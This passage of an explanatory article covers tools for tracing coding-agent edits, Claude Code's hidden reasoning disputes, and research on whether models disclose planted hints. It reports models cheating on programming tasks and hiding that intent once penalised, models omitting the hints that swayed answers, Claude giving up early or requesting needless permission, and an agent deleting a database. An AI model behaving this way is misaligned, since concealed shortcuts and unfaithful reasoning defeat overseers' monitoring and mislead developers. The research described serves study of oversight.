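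Ye and colleagues say that this reconstructs the agent's "thought process". They work from the finished output because methods that look inside a model often require access that companies do not give for their most capable models. But an explanation built from the output can only be plausible. A developer who follows a link can confirm that a function exists and resembles the new code, but not that the agent read it. Comparing the list of influences with the files the agent opened would catch some mistakes. Ye and colleagues present a design and leave its evaluation to later work.

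### One line in four tools

Suppose that all four tools worked with the agent that changed `if total > 50:` to `if total >= 50:`.

| Tool | What a developer could learn about the new line | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FlightRecorder | An agent edit added the `=` during the request to fix the test | Recorded during the run |
| AgentTrails | The edit used a path from an earlier reading of `shipping.py`; the comment is a possible second source | Inferred from matching text in the log |
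| Agentic-entropy framework | Before the edit, the model wrote that the shop's rule includes orders of exactly 50 euros | Text recorded; influence declared by the model |
| CopilotLens | The change corrects a boundary condition and probably follows the note at the top of `shipping.py` | Inferred from the finished code |

If the colleague's comment was the real cause, the framework and CopilotLens would both identify the wrong one. Both could name the shop's rule simply because it fits the edit, so their agreement might falsely reassure a developer. AgentTrails might at least list the comment as a possible cause, and the developer could test this by removing the comment and running the agent again.

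### Whether trace displays help people find errors

None of the four papers tests whether its tool helps developers find errors. But small studies of other displays test how well people can read an agent's trace, the record of its actions and messages.

The largest of these studies tested VibeTrace, which draws an agent's actions as a branching diagram and marks failed ones in red. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, gave 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about traces from real coding sessions, five to answer with VibeTrace and five with the ordinary log of the agent OpenCode. They got 95 per cent right with VibeTrace and 76 per cent with the log. They took an average of 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 100 seconds with the log.

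The study's questions were about what the agent had done, where an error occurred and what had caused it. Red marks help a lot when a command has failed, but they would not help with a wrong line that runs without an error, as the original shipping code did for every order. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether VibeTrace would help a reviewer reject bad code.

Visual displays also did better in two smaller studies. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about an agent's work with the paper's interface and 145 seconds with an existing dashboard. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people gave 21 correct answers out of 25 with a graphical viewer, but they had all used a command-line viewer first, so practice may explain some of their success.

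Hutter and Pradel (2026) tested AgentStepper, a debugger for people who build coding agents. Twelve students and doctoral candidates took part, half using AgentStepper and half using raw logs. The median score on 14 questions about one run was 67 per cent with the debugger and 64 per cent without. The participants then looked for two bugs in the software around the model. Those using AgentStepper found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for those using raw logs. The AgentStepper group also reported less frustration, 2.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.4.

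For each bug, three of five people succeeded with the debugger and one of six succeeded without it. Hutter and Pradel report both differences as statistically significant, but the groups were very small. If the debugger made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in five.

In one of the bugs, a tool returned a success message although it had not applied the agent's edit to the code. Participants could see that nothing had changed because AgentStepper saves the state of the files during the run. Similarly, the 12 users of coding agents whom Yan and colleagues interviewed doubted summaries written by agents and preferred displays based on actions they could observe.

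### More confidence without more errors found

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, with twelve people in each. In the first, participants used the agent's existing trace and missed small errors. One person believed the log's incorrect record that three items had been added to a shopping cart, when the cart contained only two.

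The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task reasonably.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the trace. A green tick marked each requirement that the agent had supposedly met. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants' overall accuracy was 77.1 per cent with the new interface and 72.9 per cent with the original trace.

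| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface made participants slightly more accurate, but only because they rejected fewer correct answers. It did not help them catch any more wrong answers. They caught errors faster, but were also more confident when they missed one.

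The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. The study is too small to give precise estimates, and participants could do the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Even so, a reviewer who sees a tidy list of completed steps in a coding tool could make the same mistake.

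Written reasoning has had a similar effect outside code review. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people followed wrong AI suggestions more often when the suggestions came with written reasoning (p = 0.004), while highlighting had no significant effect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who trusted a model's explanation more tended to detect fewer errors in it, though this correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

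Developers are also unlikely to read a whole trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they oversee agents through spot checks and quick judgement. A display that helps them choose what to check could therefore be more useful than one that explains everything.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested this use of traces with AI reviewers instead of people. The reviewers examined 339 pieces of agent-written code. A model had already listed 882 problems in the code by comparing it with reference solutions. The reviewers found 23.0 per cent of these problems when given only the diff and the project's files. The full trace raised this to 25.9 per cent on average, but helped in only four of six combinations of coding agent and review tool. A map that linked points for review to evidence in the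 trace raised it to 30.4 per cent.

One case involved cattrs, a Python library that converts data into objects and lets programmers register their own conversion functions. The coding agent wrote in its trace that its new feature would still call these functions. The reviewer tested this claim with a function that should always return an object containing 999. The new code returned 1, so it had bypassed the function. The reviewer could test the claim without knowing whether it had influenced the code.

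## Hidden and summarised reasoning in Claude Code and the model APIs

The reviewer in the cattrs case could test the agent's claim because it appeared in the trace. Developers who use models from Anthropic or OpenAI usually cannot read the reasoning trace. They get a summary of it or, with many recent models, nothing unless they change a setting. In 2026, two changes to what Claude Code displays led to public disputes, and Anthropic found a bug that had been removing earlier reasoning from the model's context.

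### From the model's text to the screen

Suppose that this time, before it edits `shipping.py`, the model writes that the colleague asked for `>=` in a comment and that the note at the top of the file is consistent with that. The model runs on a server and sends its output to the developer's computer through an API (application programming interface), a service that accepts requests from programs such as Claude Code and returns the model's responses.

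Anthropic's API returns reasoning in a block with two main fields. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's documentation as of November 2026, the field `signature` contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The field `thinking` is for readable text, but this text is never the trace itself. A second model writes a summary of the trace, and the model doing the task never receives that summary. A setting called `display` determines whether the developer gets the summary. If the setting is "omitted", the block looks like this:

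```json
{
  "type": "thinking",
  "thinking": "",
  "signature": "EosnCkYICxIMMb3LzNrMu..."
}
```

The developer's program sends the block back unchanged with its next request. Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning back into the prompt. The server ignores anything the program has written into the empty field. The model can therefore build on its remark about the comment, but the developer cannot read or edit the remark.

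The encrypted reasoning in Bolin's example from Codex works the same way. OpenAI's May 2025 guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, says that when customers do not allow OpenAI to store their data, the server discards the decrypted text after using it. By late 2025, Google had a similar system for its Gemini models. Developers could request summaries, and encrypted "thought signatures" carried the reasoning from one request to the next.

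Developers pay for the full trace even if they see none of it, so they at least know how long it was. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model o4-mini used 148 tokens to tell a joke, and 128 of them were reasoning. If the shipping repair took 2,000 tokens of reasoning, a developer would know that the model wrote a lot about it, but not whether it mentioned the comment.

Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not work either. On several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic may refuse the request and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Even if the model complied, it would be writing a new text, as Replit's agent did when Lemkin asked why it had deleted his database.

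### How the defaults changed between 2025 and 2026

According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning trace, while the newer Claude 4 models returned a summary. Customers who needed the full text in "rare cases" could contact the sales team. A year later, Anthropic's newest models returned neither the full trace nor a summary by default. According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers have to request summaries, and some may first need OpenAI to verify their organisation.

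| Models | Date of the documentation | What developers get by default | What they can get by changing a setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 2025 | Full trace | – |
| Claude 4 models up to Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | Summary | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | November 2026 | Summary | Empty field |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and newer models | November 2026 | Empty field | Summary |
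| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | May 2025 | No reasoning text | Summary |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | No reasoning text | Summary |

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026. A team whose software recorded the summaries from Opus 4.6 would have recorded empty fields after switching to Opus 4.7, unless someone also changed the setting.

This affects anyone who wants to keep the agent's reasoning as evidence. In a June 2026 post, *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking*, the blogger 0o_MrPatrick_o0 described searching local session logs for Claude's reasoning and finding a signature about 600 characters long but no text. The blogger advises developers to know this before they promise anyone an audit trail. The framework from *Beyond the 'Diff'* would have the same problem. With a recent Claude model and default settings, it would have no stated reasons to store,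 and with summaries switched on, it would store a second model's summary of them.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and whoever runs it can read everything it writes. OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss, write their reasoning to a separate channel named "analysis". But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises companies that build products on these models to show users a summary instead of that channel, because the raw text might contain harmful material or reveal the company's instructions to the model. A developer who uses a coding tool built on gpt-oss may therefore see no more of the model's reasoning than a Codex user does.

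### What a summary may leave out

Anthropic says summarisation "preserves the key ideas" of the reasoning, but gives no measurement to support this. OpenAI's guides don't include one either, and no independent measurement seems to be public.

A summariser may drop the comment to save space. In ChatGPT and the API, OpenAI's summariser also blocks harmful content in the reasoning. Anthropic's API sometimes returns a block of reasoning only in encrypted form, for safety reasons. The shipping bug is unlikely to trigger such a filter, but a repair to a login system might, because the reasoning could discuss how an attacker would get in.

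In an example in OpenAI's documentation, a developer asks for the capital of France and the model answers that it is Paris. The reasoning summary, which is several times longer than the answer, describes a plan to mention the city's history and art and perhaps add "a hint of that charm", none of which appears in the answer. The developer cannot tell whether the model considered these additions and decided against them or the summariser made them up.

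On some recent models, summary text may not come from reasoning. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and several others can write the user a progress update before a tool call, covering what the model has just found and what it will do next. If summaries are on, Anthropic's API returns summaries of these updates in the same kind of block as summaries of reasoning, so developers cannot tell the two apart. A newer setting, "updates", which was still in beta in November 2026, returns only the progress updates. A display that uses it is easier to interpret because everything in it is written for the user.

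A measurement of summaries could use planted information. For the shipping bug, researchers would look at runs in which the colleague's comment demonstrably affected the edit. The chance that a developer learns about it from the summary is

P(comment in summary) = P(comment in trace) × P(summary keeps it, given that it is in the trace)

assuming that the summariser never adds a comment the trace doesn't mention. Suppose the trace mentions the comment in 60 per cent of these runs, and the summariser keeps it in 70 per cent of those. The developer then sees it in 42 per cent of the runs. In 40 per cent, the model never wrote it down, and in the other 18 per cent the summariser dropped it. With an empty field, the developer never sees it.

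Anyone could run this test on gpt-oss with their own summariser, but the result would not apply to Anthropic's or OpenAI's summarisers, which may have different instructions. The two companies have both the traces and the summaries, so they could measure this directly.

### File names replaced by counts

The first dispute over Claude Code was about the record of actions. In early 2026, version 2.1.20 replaced the names of the files Claude had read with a count, such as "Read 3 files". In the shipping example, a developer would have seen that Claude read two files, but not that they were `shipping.py` and the test file. If Claude had opened an outdated copy of the shipping code by mistake, the screen would have looked the same.

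Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team defended the change on the forum Hacker News in February 2026, posting as bcherny. He wrote that when Claude Code came out, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. He said it now often ran for minutes, hours or days, and its output could overwhelm people in a terminal. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before its release. Cherny said that most users preferred it, but admitted that it had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

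Several developers replied that they used the file names to stop the agent early. One, a chief technology officer, explained that in a large company's code, files with "payment" in their names may belong to different parts of the business. He wanted to see in the first three seconds whether Claude had picked the right ones, so that he could turn to another task. Another said that interrupting Claude early to add context had saved thousands of tokens. A third asked what use it was to know that Claude had read four files. Cherny answered that Anthropic was trying to find a balance and still wanted users to have some understanding of what the model was doing.

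Anthropic responded by changing verbose mode, which had shown much more than file names, so that it showed file paths. Pressing Ctrl+O showed the reasoning and the output of subagents. This caused new confusion, because many of the people who had complained thought "verbose mode" still meant the older, more detailed output. Cherny agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed the mode, and he promised better output from subagents and more messages in the detailed view. A long detailed view is less helpful to people who use screen readers, because they can't glance over it and skip what they don't need.

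Claude Code hid the file names on screen but still recorded every action in session logs on the user's computer. Tessl, which makes a package manager for agent skills, describes a tool built by a developer who was tired of the hidden details. The tool reads these logs and reconstructs the agent's reads, edits, searches and other tool calls. No such tool could reconstruct the reasoning from the logs that 0o_MrPatrick_o0 found.

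### Reasoning hidden by default

Claude Code then stopped showing reasoning by default. The change's technical name, `redact-thinking-2026-02-12`, became known through a GitHub complaint by Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she found the introduction of hidden reasoning correlated strongly with worse results on complex tasks. Claude had begun to edit code before researching it properly. About ten times a day, it also gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission; her team had recorded no such cases before early March.

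In his April 2026 reply, also posted on Hacker News, Cherny called the change "UI-only", meaning that it affected the user interface but not the model's reasoning. He wrote that Claude Code hid the reasoning because most people didn't look at it and because leaving out the summaries made responses faster. Developers could restore the summaries with the `showThinkingSummaries` setting. He suspected that the missing text had distorted Laurenzo's analysis. If she had used Claude to examine the stored transcripts, it might have concluded from the missing text that the model hadn't reasoned.

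But Cherny did not dispute that Claude had been reasoning less. The complaint put the drop at about 67 per cent by late February, and he named two changes that could have contributed. On 9 February, with Opus 4.6, Claude Code began letting the model determine how long to reason. On 3 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort, a setting for how much work the model puts into a response, from high to medium. Only the first change came early enough to explain a drop by late February, but the second coincides with the problems Laurenzo's team recorded from early March. Her correlation doesn't show that hiding the text made Claude worse, since Anthropic also reduced the amount of reasoning at around that time.

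Hiding the reasoning did make the reduction harder to notice. A developer used to long reasoning might become suspicious when it shrinks to a line or two, but brief and long reasoning look the same when the display is empty. Anthropic had announced the lower effort in a dialog and displayed the setting when users opened Claude Code. Even so, one developer in the thread below Cherny's reply did not know about the change until the quality of the output fell, and estimated that the repairs had taken a day.

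### How developers use the reasoning text

Developers in the two Hacker News threads gave practical reasons for wanting to see the reasoning. One often noticed while reading it that they had left an instruction out of the prompt. Another used it to understand what had gone wrong before rolling back and trying again. A third had often seen Claude write that it needed to look at several things to understand a problem, and then not look at them. When the reasoning was visible, this developer could interrupt and tell Claude to look at what it had skipped.

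One developer used a program to watch the reasoning of unsupervised agents for certain words and interrupt them when it found one. If Claude described a fix as "pragmatic", the program instructed it to make the correct fix instead. The program also reacted to "pre-existing issue", a phrase that, in this developer's experience, Claude used for bugs it had caused itself. Another developer replied that, in their own projects, Claude had been right about pre-existing issues. Such a rule may therefore interrupt good work too, and whether it helps depends on how often the phrase comes before a mistake in a particular project.

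Most of these uses don't require the reasoning to be faithful. A developer who reads in it that the free-shipping rule starts at 60 euros has found a misunderstanding the agent needs corrected, whatever role that sentence plays in the model's computation. The text is useful if it often predicts what the agent will do next, though it's uncertain whether it does. One commenter had seen Claude write confusing nonsense in its reasoning many times and then take the right action. Another pointed out that the code is always a better guide to what the agent has done.

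Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to use the text later as evidence of why the agent made a change. Several commenters cited Anthropic's research on how often models fail to mention what influenced them, which the next section covers. One guessed that this research was a reason for hiding the text, but Cherny did not give that reason.

### The bug that discarded earlier reasoning

When Cherny wrote that the display change did not affect reasoning, a separate fault was affecting it in some sessions. He describes medium effort as the current default, so he must have written his reply before Anthropic returned to high effort on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published later that month, the fault was in Claude Code from 26 March until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April in version 2.1.101.

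Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can use its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a long pause, the cache is gone and the server has to process the conversation again. To save users some of that cost, Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when they returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code clear it again on every turn for the rest of the session.

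Suppose a developer gives Claude three prompts, takes a 90-minute break and then gives it three more. As designed, Claude would still have had its reasoning from the fourth prompt when it started on the sixth. With the bug, each request kept only the most recent block of reasoning, so the reasoning from the fourth prompt was gone, although the edits based on it were still in the conversation. If the developer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current turn.

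Users noticed that Claude had started forgetting things, repeating itself and choosing odd tools. Some also complained of reaching their usage limits sooner. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because each deletion changed the conversation and made the cached copy useless.

The record of actions remained correct throughout, and a developer could have found repeated commands in it. The reasoning text would have misled developers who had summaries switched on. They could scroll up and read the reasons for an edit, and would have assumed that the model still had access to them. If they had asked Claude about that edit, it would have had to work out a plausible reason from the code.

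Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and the bug appeared only in sessions left idle. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, as did a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which Anthropic said "suppressed this bug" in most command-line sessions.

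Anthropic doesn't identify this display change. It could be the one Cherny had called UI-only, but the two accounts don't establish that. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the change prevented the bug in those sessions or only hid it. If the change prevented the bug, it affected what the model received, and developers would have reason to doubt that display settings in Claude Code never affect the model's work.

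The episode and a test by OpenAI are both some evidence that models use their earlier reasoning. In OpenAI's test, keeping the reasoning between tool calls improved results on the programming benchmark SWE-bench by about 3 per cent. Neither shows that the reasoning is faithful. A model could rely on its notes about how the marketplace rounds prices but never mention the comment that led it to make an edit.

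Anthropic describes a related mistake in the same report. On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Scores fell by 3 per cent in one of its evaluations, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later. The limit applied to text that users could see, which suggests that writing this text may also help Claude do the task. But the instruction also limited final answers, and Anthropic writes that it did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the drop could have another cause.

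Models can still lose their earlier reasoning in ordinary use. If a developer switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 mid-conversation, Anthropic's API drops the earlier reasoning without an error message, because Opus 5.5 can't read it. On 4 November 2026, Anthropic noted in Claude Code's changelog that the model's earlier reasoning could now disappear when developers resumed some older conversations. In either case, a developer can ask the agent to write its main findings and decisions to a file before continuing. The file might not accurately record why the agent did what it did, but the next model and the developer can both read it.

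### Reasons for withholding the trace

Cherny gave speed as the reason. Anthropic's documentation partly supports him, stating that the final answer starts to appear sooner if the server doesn't have to send any reasoning text. But the same page states that summarising adds only minimal delay, and neither source gives a figure. Speed also can't explain why the raw trace is unavailable to developers. A developer in the April thread asked for it because it needs no summariser and would avoid the extra delay.

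Anthropic also writes that summaries prevent misuse, but does not explain what kind. OpenAI's guide for gpt-oss warns that raw reasoning can contain harmful content or leak instructions. These are good reasons to filter what the public sees in a chat product, but weaker reasons to hide reasoning from a developer whose agent is repairing the developer's own shipping code. OpenAI lets anyone who runs gpt-oss read its raw reasoning, so it evidently does not consider such text too dangerous for developers in general. However, more capable models might produce more dangerous reasoning, and a company cannot withhold the reasoning of a model that people run on their own computers.

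Many developers in the thread believed the real reason was to stop competitors from copying the model. A competitor can train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which is called distillation, and detailed reasoning is especially useful for this. One commenter asked why Anthropic would worry about copying if the reasoning wasn't a faithful account of the model's thinking. Another answered that the text improves a model's performance even if it isn't faithful, which would make it worth copying.

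This explanation fits the technical arrangements better than speed does. It would account for the encryption, the refusals to repeat reasoning in an answer, and the rule that reasoning from some of the newest Claude models works only in the account that produced it or one linked to it. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the reasoning trace when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Summaries make copying harder but can't prevent it, because a competitor can still collect the model's answers, code and tool calls.

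### Training pressure on reasoning text

OpenAI gave a further reason in 2024. It wanted to be able to monitor the trace for signs of bad behaviour, which works only if the model has not learned to make its reasoning look good. During training, a grader (a program or another model) scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose the grader also reads the trace and deducts points whenever the model writes that it is copying an answer from a comment. The model could raise its score either by no longer relying on such comments or by relying on them without writing about it, and the grader would reward both equally.

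OpenAI's researchers reported an experiment of this kind in March 2025. Their model cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to. When they penalised these statements during training, the model learned to hide its intention and still cheated at a significant rate. OpenAI says it therefore keeps reasoning traces away from automated graders during training.

A company could show users the full trace while still keeping it from graders and refusing to train on it. But once millions of people can read a model's reasoning, some will complain about rude, confused or embarrassing passages, and the company will be tempted to train the model not to produce them. A separate summariser removes much of that temptation, because the company can make the summaries polite and readable without changing the trace. A polite, readable summary is therefore no evidence that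 the trace behind it is equally unobjectionable.

An untouched trace mainly benefits the company, which can monitor it. Developers benefit only indirectly, if the company finds a problem and acts on it. In the shipping example, OpenAI or Anthropic could search its traces for cases where the model followed a comment without checking the rule, but the developer could not.

Withholding the reasoning trace from graders may also not be enough to keep the trace informative. The same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that rewards answers for sounding confident and never mentioning a shortcut could lead the model to write its reasoning the same way. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

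## Planted hints: whether models mention what swayed their answer

In the shipping repair, the colleague's comment, the shop's rule and the test all pointed to the same edit, so a developer could not isolate the comment's influence. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a hint that points to an answer the model doesn't give without it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers can check whether the trace mentions the hint. Models often leave it out, but it is hard to establish how often. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) lists disclosure rates of 39, 75 and 95 per cent for a single model, DeepSeek-R1.

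### One question asked twice

Suppose a shop offers free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more, and researchers ask a model which condition the shop's code should test. The options are (A) `total > 50`, (B) `total >= 50`, (C) `total == 50` and (D) `total < 50`. The model answers B.

The researchers pick one of the wrong options at random, say A. They ask the question again in a new conversation, adding that a Stanford computer science professor believes the answer is A. This time the model answers A. In its trace, the model argues that free shipping begins once an order passes 50 euros, so the total has to exceed 50, and it does not mention the professor.

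Only a switch to the hinted option counts. If the model had stayed with B, the hint would have had no visible effect, and a move to C would need another explanation. The disclosure rate, which most papers call the faithfulness rate, is

D = M / S

where S is the number of answers that switched to the hinted option and M is the number of those switches for which the trace discloses the hint.

Some answers would have switched anyway, because small changes in a prompt can change a model's answer. In those cases the hint had no influence to disclose, so counting them makes the model look less open than it is. A simple correction subtracts them:

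D′ = M / (S − C), with C ≈ R / (n − 2)

Here n is the number of options, R is the number of answers that changed to an option other than the hinted one, and C is the estimated number of answers that switched to the hinted option by chance. The estimate assumes that a chance switch is equally likely to land on any of the other options, and the correction assumes that the model never discloses the hint when it switches by chance.

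For example, suppose that in 100 questions with four options, 30 answers move to the hinted option and 12 of the traces for those answers mention the hint. Another 8 answers move to the two remaining options, an average of 4 each, so about 4 of the 30 switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. Excluding them raises the share of traces that mention the hint from 12/30, or 40 per cent, to 12/26, or 46 per cent. This corrects the average but doesn't identify which switches were chance, so the test can't firmly establish whether a single trace left out a hint that swayed the answer.

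### The first experiments

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the correct option was in the same position every time in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks. The models' detailed justifications for the wrong answers never mentioned the position.

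*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* disputes broader claims about unfaithfulness but agrees that the experiment refutes the simplest picture, in which the question shapes the reasoning and only the reasoning shapes the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the test to two models trained to reason at length before answering, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. They took their questions from MMLU, which covers exams in 57 subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They used six kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, a visual pattern, an answer key in the question's metadata, the code of a grading program, and information that someone had obtained improperly.

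*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude disclosed the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so a long trace did not indicate openness.

Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which is training with a grader's scores. When the grader scored only the final answer, disclosure rose modestly at first and then levelled off. In a separate experiment, the models learned to earn high scores by exploiting hints, but according to Young, they disclosed this less than 2 per cent of the time.

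That seems to conflict with OpenAI's March 2025 experiment, in which a model that cheated on programming tasks often wrote that it intended to. The two rates are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differed. One plausible reason for the difference is that cheating on a programming task takes several steps that the model has to plan, while it can copy a hinted letter without writing anything about it.

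### Twelve open-weight models

Young's *Lie to Me* ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five hints that added text to the prompt led models to switch to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs that contained them. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace disclosed the hint. It found disclosure in 69.7 per cent of cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

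| What the hint told the model | Answers that switched | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This is the answer in a key that someone accessed without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

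Models were least likely to disclose the two hints that exert social pressure. Young suggests that admitting deference may conflict with training for independent reasoning, while safety training may encourage models to mention rule-breaking. The wording may also matter, since the hint about the stolen key included an explicit instruction to use the information, and a model that follows an instruction has an obvious reason to refer to it.

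Young does not correct for chance switches, which probably matters most for the earlier-answer hint. The sixth hint added no text and only moved the target option to position A, yet answers switched in 186 of 5,976 runs. If all of these switches were due to chance, and chance produced as many with every other hint, correcting for it would raise disclosure from 35.5 to about 50 per cent for the earlier-answer hint, but only from 79.4 to about 84 per cent for the stolen key. These corrections are too large if the position influenced some of the 186 answers, as it may have. Either way, models would still disclose the stolen key more often than the earlier answer.

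Size explained little of the difference between models. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but their disclosure rates were 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. The newer DeepSeek model disclosed more than the older one, and the same was true of the two Qwen models. Young takes this as a sign that training matters more than size, though two pairs of models are weak evidence.

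A model with a high disclosure rate can also be swayed often without saying so. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed 68.3 per cent of its switches and Seed-1.6-Flash only 39.7 per cent. But Qwen followed the hints about twice as often, so it had roughly 415 undisclosed switches to Seed's 369. A developer choosing between them would need both the disclosure rate and the number of undisclosed switches.

### Deciding what counts as a disclosure

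Young's rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice the rate from Chen and colleagues. A third study, by Chua and Evans, found 59 per cent for the same model, according to Barez and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, and the model may have changed between the tests, which could help explain the difference. The studies may also have defined disclosure differently, and Young tested this by having different classifiers judge the same 10,276 traces.

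One of them first searches each trace for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and counts any match as a disclosure. If there is no match, a panel of three language models reads at most 4,000 characters of the trace and votes on it. The other is the Claude Sonnet 4 judge, which is instructed to decide whether the trace relies on the hint as a reason for the answer.

| Hint | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
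|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Professor | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The paper's overall figure is that the word search alone found disclosures in 74.4 per cent of the traces. Its breakdown by hint type implies about 82 per cent, so the overall figure is doubtful.

For the professor hint, the search and panel found a disclosure in 883 traces where Claude did not, and the reverse happened only twice. In many of these traces, the model being tested reports what the professor thinks, says it will analyse the question independently and arrives at the professor's answer. In the shipping question, for example, it might note that the professor favours A, work through the offer's wording and conclude that A is right. The search counts such a trace because it mentions the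 professor, but Claude tends to reject it because the trace presents the professor's view as irrelevant.

Young considers both readings defensible, and they suit different purposes. A developer who wants to know what might have influenced the agent can use any mention, since it gives them something to check. Someone who wants an accurate account of why the answer changed needs the stricter standard, because the answer changed when the professor's opinion was added, but the model's trace presents the change as the result of independent analysis.

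The choice of classifier also affects which model ranks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the search and panel but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rises from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The top and bottom of the list do stay fairly similar, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.67.

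No person labelled these traces, so nobody knows which classifier comes closer to a careful human reading. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did compare their judge, the small model gpt-oss-20b, with their own annotations. The two agreed in 80 per cent of cases, but most traces in that study mentioned no hint, and a judge can agree on those without being good at finding mentions. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. False reports and missed mentions were about equally common, so they nearly cancel out in the overall rate of mentions, but the judge's verdict on any one trace is unreliable.

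### Hints named in the reasoning but not in the answer

All these rates come from reasoning traces, which many developers never see. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases from the same experiment and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
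| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

When such words appeared in the reasoning, they also appeared in the answer in only 37 per cent of cases. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 94.7 per cent of cases for Step-3.5-Flash, but in 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. For gpt-oss-120b, they appeared in 93 per cent of its reasoning traces and in none of its 819 answers.

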